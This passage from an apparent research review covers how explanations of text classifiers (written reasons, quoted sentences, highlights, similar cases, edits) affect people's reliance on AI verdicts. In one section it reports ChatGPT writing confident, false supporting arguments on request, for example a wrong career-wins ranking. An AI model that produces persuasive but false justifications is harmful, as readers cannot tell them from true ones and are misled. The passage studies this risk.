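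A more recent study also suggests that people use source text and written reasons together. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts could open the evidence behind an AI system's verdict on a claim. Participants relied on the evidence in all conditions. They used it less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This supports linking each part of a text classifier's written reason to the sentences behind it, so that readers with doubts can check those sentences quickly.

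### What people check in a written reason

A model can invent facts when it writes its own reasons, but not when it quotes the document exactly. The study by Si and colleagues included the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third when asked to support the claim, and correctly wrote that he ranked fifth when asked to argue against it. Readers who saw both reasons had to decide which to believe, and the false one sounded as confident as the true one.

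Si and colleagues analysed comments from people who saw reasons for both answers. In 41.8% of the comments, people said they had relied on comparing how convincing the two reasons were. In another 26.9%, both reasons pointed to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was assigned. Such failures can help readers, but a model that is better at defending false claims might produce fewer of them.

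In the earlier reading experiments, by contrast, extracts for both answers helped readers choose, while written arguments added no benefit. The two studies used different questions and writers, so the comparison is indirect, but it makes sense that a quotation is easier to check than an argument. Both can mislead by leaving things out, but an argument can also misstate the evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

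A written reason can give readers a clue that a selected sentence lacks, because its conclusion can contradict its own evidence. For example, ChatGPT said that a true claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes's death in Massachusetts was false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts. One reader noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. People who saw only a written reason cited this kind of contradiction in 40.7% of the cases where they overcame a wrong verdict. A selected sentence can also conflict with the verdict, but readers have to make the connection themselves to see the conflict.

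### Highlighted words and similar cases

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) directly compared similar cases with highlights in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* and found that similar cases did better. Half of their 26 participants read online biographies and guessed each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher. The other half used a table of facts to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

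Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with an AI system's prediction, using one format for eight cases and the other for the rest. For the biographies, the first format coloured the ten words with the largest LIME weights, red if they supported the prediction and blue if they supported another profession. The second showed the two most similar biographies from the training data, each with the AI system's prediction and the person's true profession. For the income task, a bar chart of LIME weights replaced the coloured words. Five of the eight predictions in each format were right. The AI systems were random forests, which are much simpler than current language models.

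The LIME explanations did not improve people's decisions compared with working alone, and they increased overreliance. The similar cases reduced overreliance and helped people do better than they or the AI system did alone. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. With 26 people and three wrong predictions each, it includes only 78 decisions per format in which people could have accepted a wrong prediction.

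Participants also thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the difference. Highlights on the biography affected how people read it. One participant described the method as "scan the pink, scan the blue" and said the display discouraged further reading. With similar cases, people could read the biography and form their own opinion before looking at the examples.

The true labels probably helped too. If the AI system had mistaken a similar professor for a surgeon, people could see that it might be making the same mistake again. The highlights did not show this. A system that has labelled examples can fairly use them, but this means the study compared different information as well as different formats. A fairer test of the format would give both groups the same information about the system's past errors. People could not succeed just by copying the true labels of the similar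 cases, which would have been right only about 60% of the time for biographies and 63% for incomes.

The result may not hold for every audience or kind of example. Nearly three quarters of the participants used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature weights at helping people rely on a model appropriately. Long examples also add reading. Showing two similar film reviews of 32 sentences each would triple the reader's work, unless the display showed only selected sentences from them.

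### Edited texts

There are good theoretical reasons to expect edited texts to help. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists counterfactual explanations, which include minimal edits, as one of three main ways to explain a single prediction, alongside feature-based and example-based explanations. It also cites Miller's argument that human explanations are contrastive, meaning people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. An edit that changes the prediction from "negative" to "positive" answers this kind of question directly.

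The evidence from users is much weaker. Step-by-step edits made by a program did not clearly help people in Hase and Bansal's simulation tests on text. A current language model could write more natural edits, but we can't tell from that older experiment whether people would learn more from them.

Even a natural edit may not help people notice that a label is wrong. Suppose a review contains three paragraphs of praise and one complaint, and the classifier labels it negative. Replacing the complaint with praise would flip the label, showing that the complaint mattered but not that the classifier had ignored the existing praise. An edit that strengthened the existing praise without changing the label would be more revealing, but a method that searches for the smallest change that flips the label would never display it.

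### Adding an explanation to a highlight

Some highlights are confusing even when they are accurate. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words that seem to support the wrong label. In their collection of Amazon reviews, "problems" is evidence for a positive review because people write things like "no more problems". "Fit" is evidence for a negative review of a car product because customers tend to mention fit only when the product doesn't fit. They trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each of five types of product.

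The researchers tested three ways to explain such words on 300 people. A pie chart showed what share of the training reviews containing the word were positive. A second display listed 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. A third grouped common phrases by sentiment, such as "without any problems" and "problems with". Six groups of 50 people each saw one of these explanations, the chart combined with either the reviews or the phrases, or no explanation. Each person judged four words.

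Without an explanation, people were right half the time about which sentiment a word supported, no better than chance. In a quarter of cases, they guessed correctly and also agreed that an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. Combining the chart with either reviews or phrases gave the best results overall. It also improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system and how much they trusted it. None of the displays made people more confident in their own answers.

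Seeing the chart alone raised accuracy on both questions, but a correct answer can be poor evidence of understanding. The chart practically gave away the answer to the first question, because it showed which sentiment was more common. People did not find the chart significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than no explanation, and they had trouble listing situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. People who saw only the reviews or only the phrases were significantly better at listing such situations than those with no explanation. Reviews alone did not significantly improve guesses about the word's sentiment, perhaps because people saw equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

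Selected sentences would solve some of these puzzles without added notes or examples. A reader who sees "I have had no problems since I installed it" can tell at once why the sentence supports a positive label. But a sentence can be as puzzling as a word if the pattern behind it only appears across many documents. If a classifier treats plot summaries as evidence of a negative review, a reader can't tell why from a single summary. A few similar reviews and their labels could show the reader the pattern, and a written note could describe it.

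Another option is to use human input to choose which highlights people see. Lai and colleagues used it to predict which words readers would consider relevant to a review's sentiment, then prioritized those words in the display. The input came from the participants themselves in one experiment with 118 people, and from a panel of similar people in another with 161. Lai and colleagues found evidence that the selected highlights improved decisions and reduced overreliance compared with ordinary highlights. They attribute some of the benefits in the first experiment to the chance to give input.

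This is somewhat surprising, because hiding odd highlights removes a clue that a model may be wrong. Perhaps when a model has little sensible evidence for a label, removing the irrelevant words leaves the display looking sparse, which makes readers suspicious. But people may then not discover which irrelevant words the model relies on, and for a developer looking for faults, those words could be the most important part of the explanation.

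Highlights can also be turned into written reasons, and Sun's thesis presents two methods for doing this that aim to keep the reasons faithful to the model, concise and helpful. Such reasons could give readers the missing rule while tying it to particular words in the document. The conversion needs its own tests because a faithful highlight does not guarantee a faithful or useful written reason. Rewriting can also leave out facts, which may be why fluent rewrites did worse than quoted sentences in Hong and Roth's simulation tests. Showing the original sentence next to the written reason would let readers notice such omissions.
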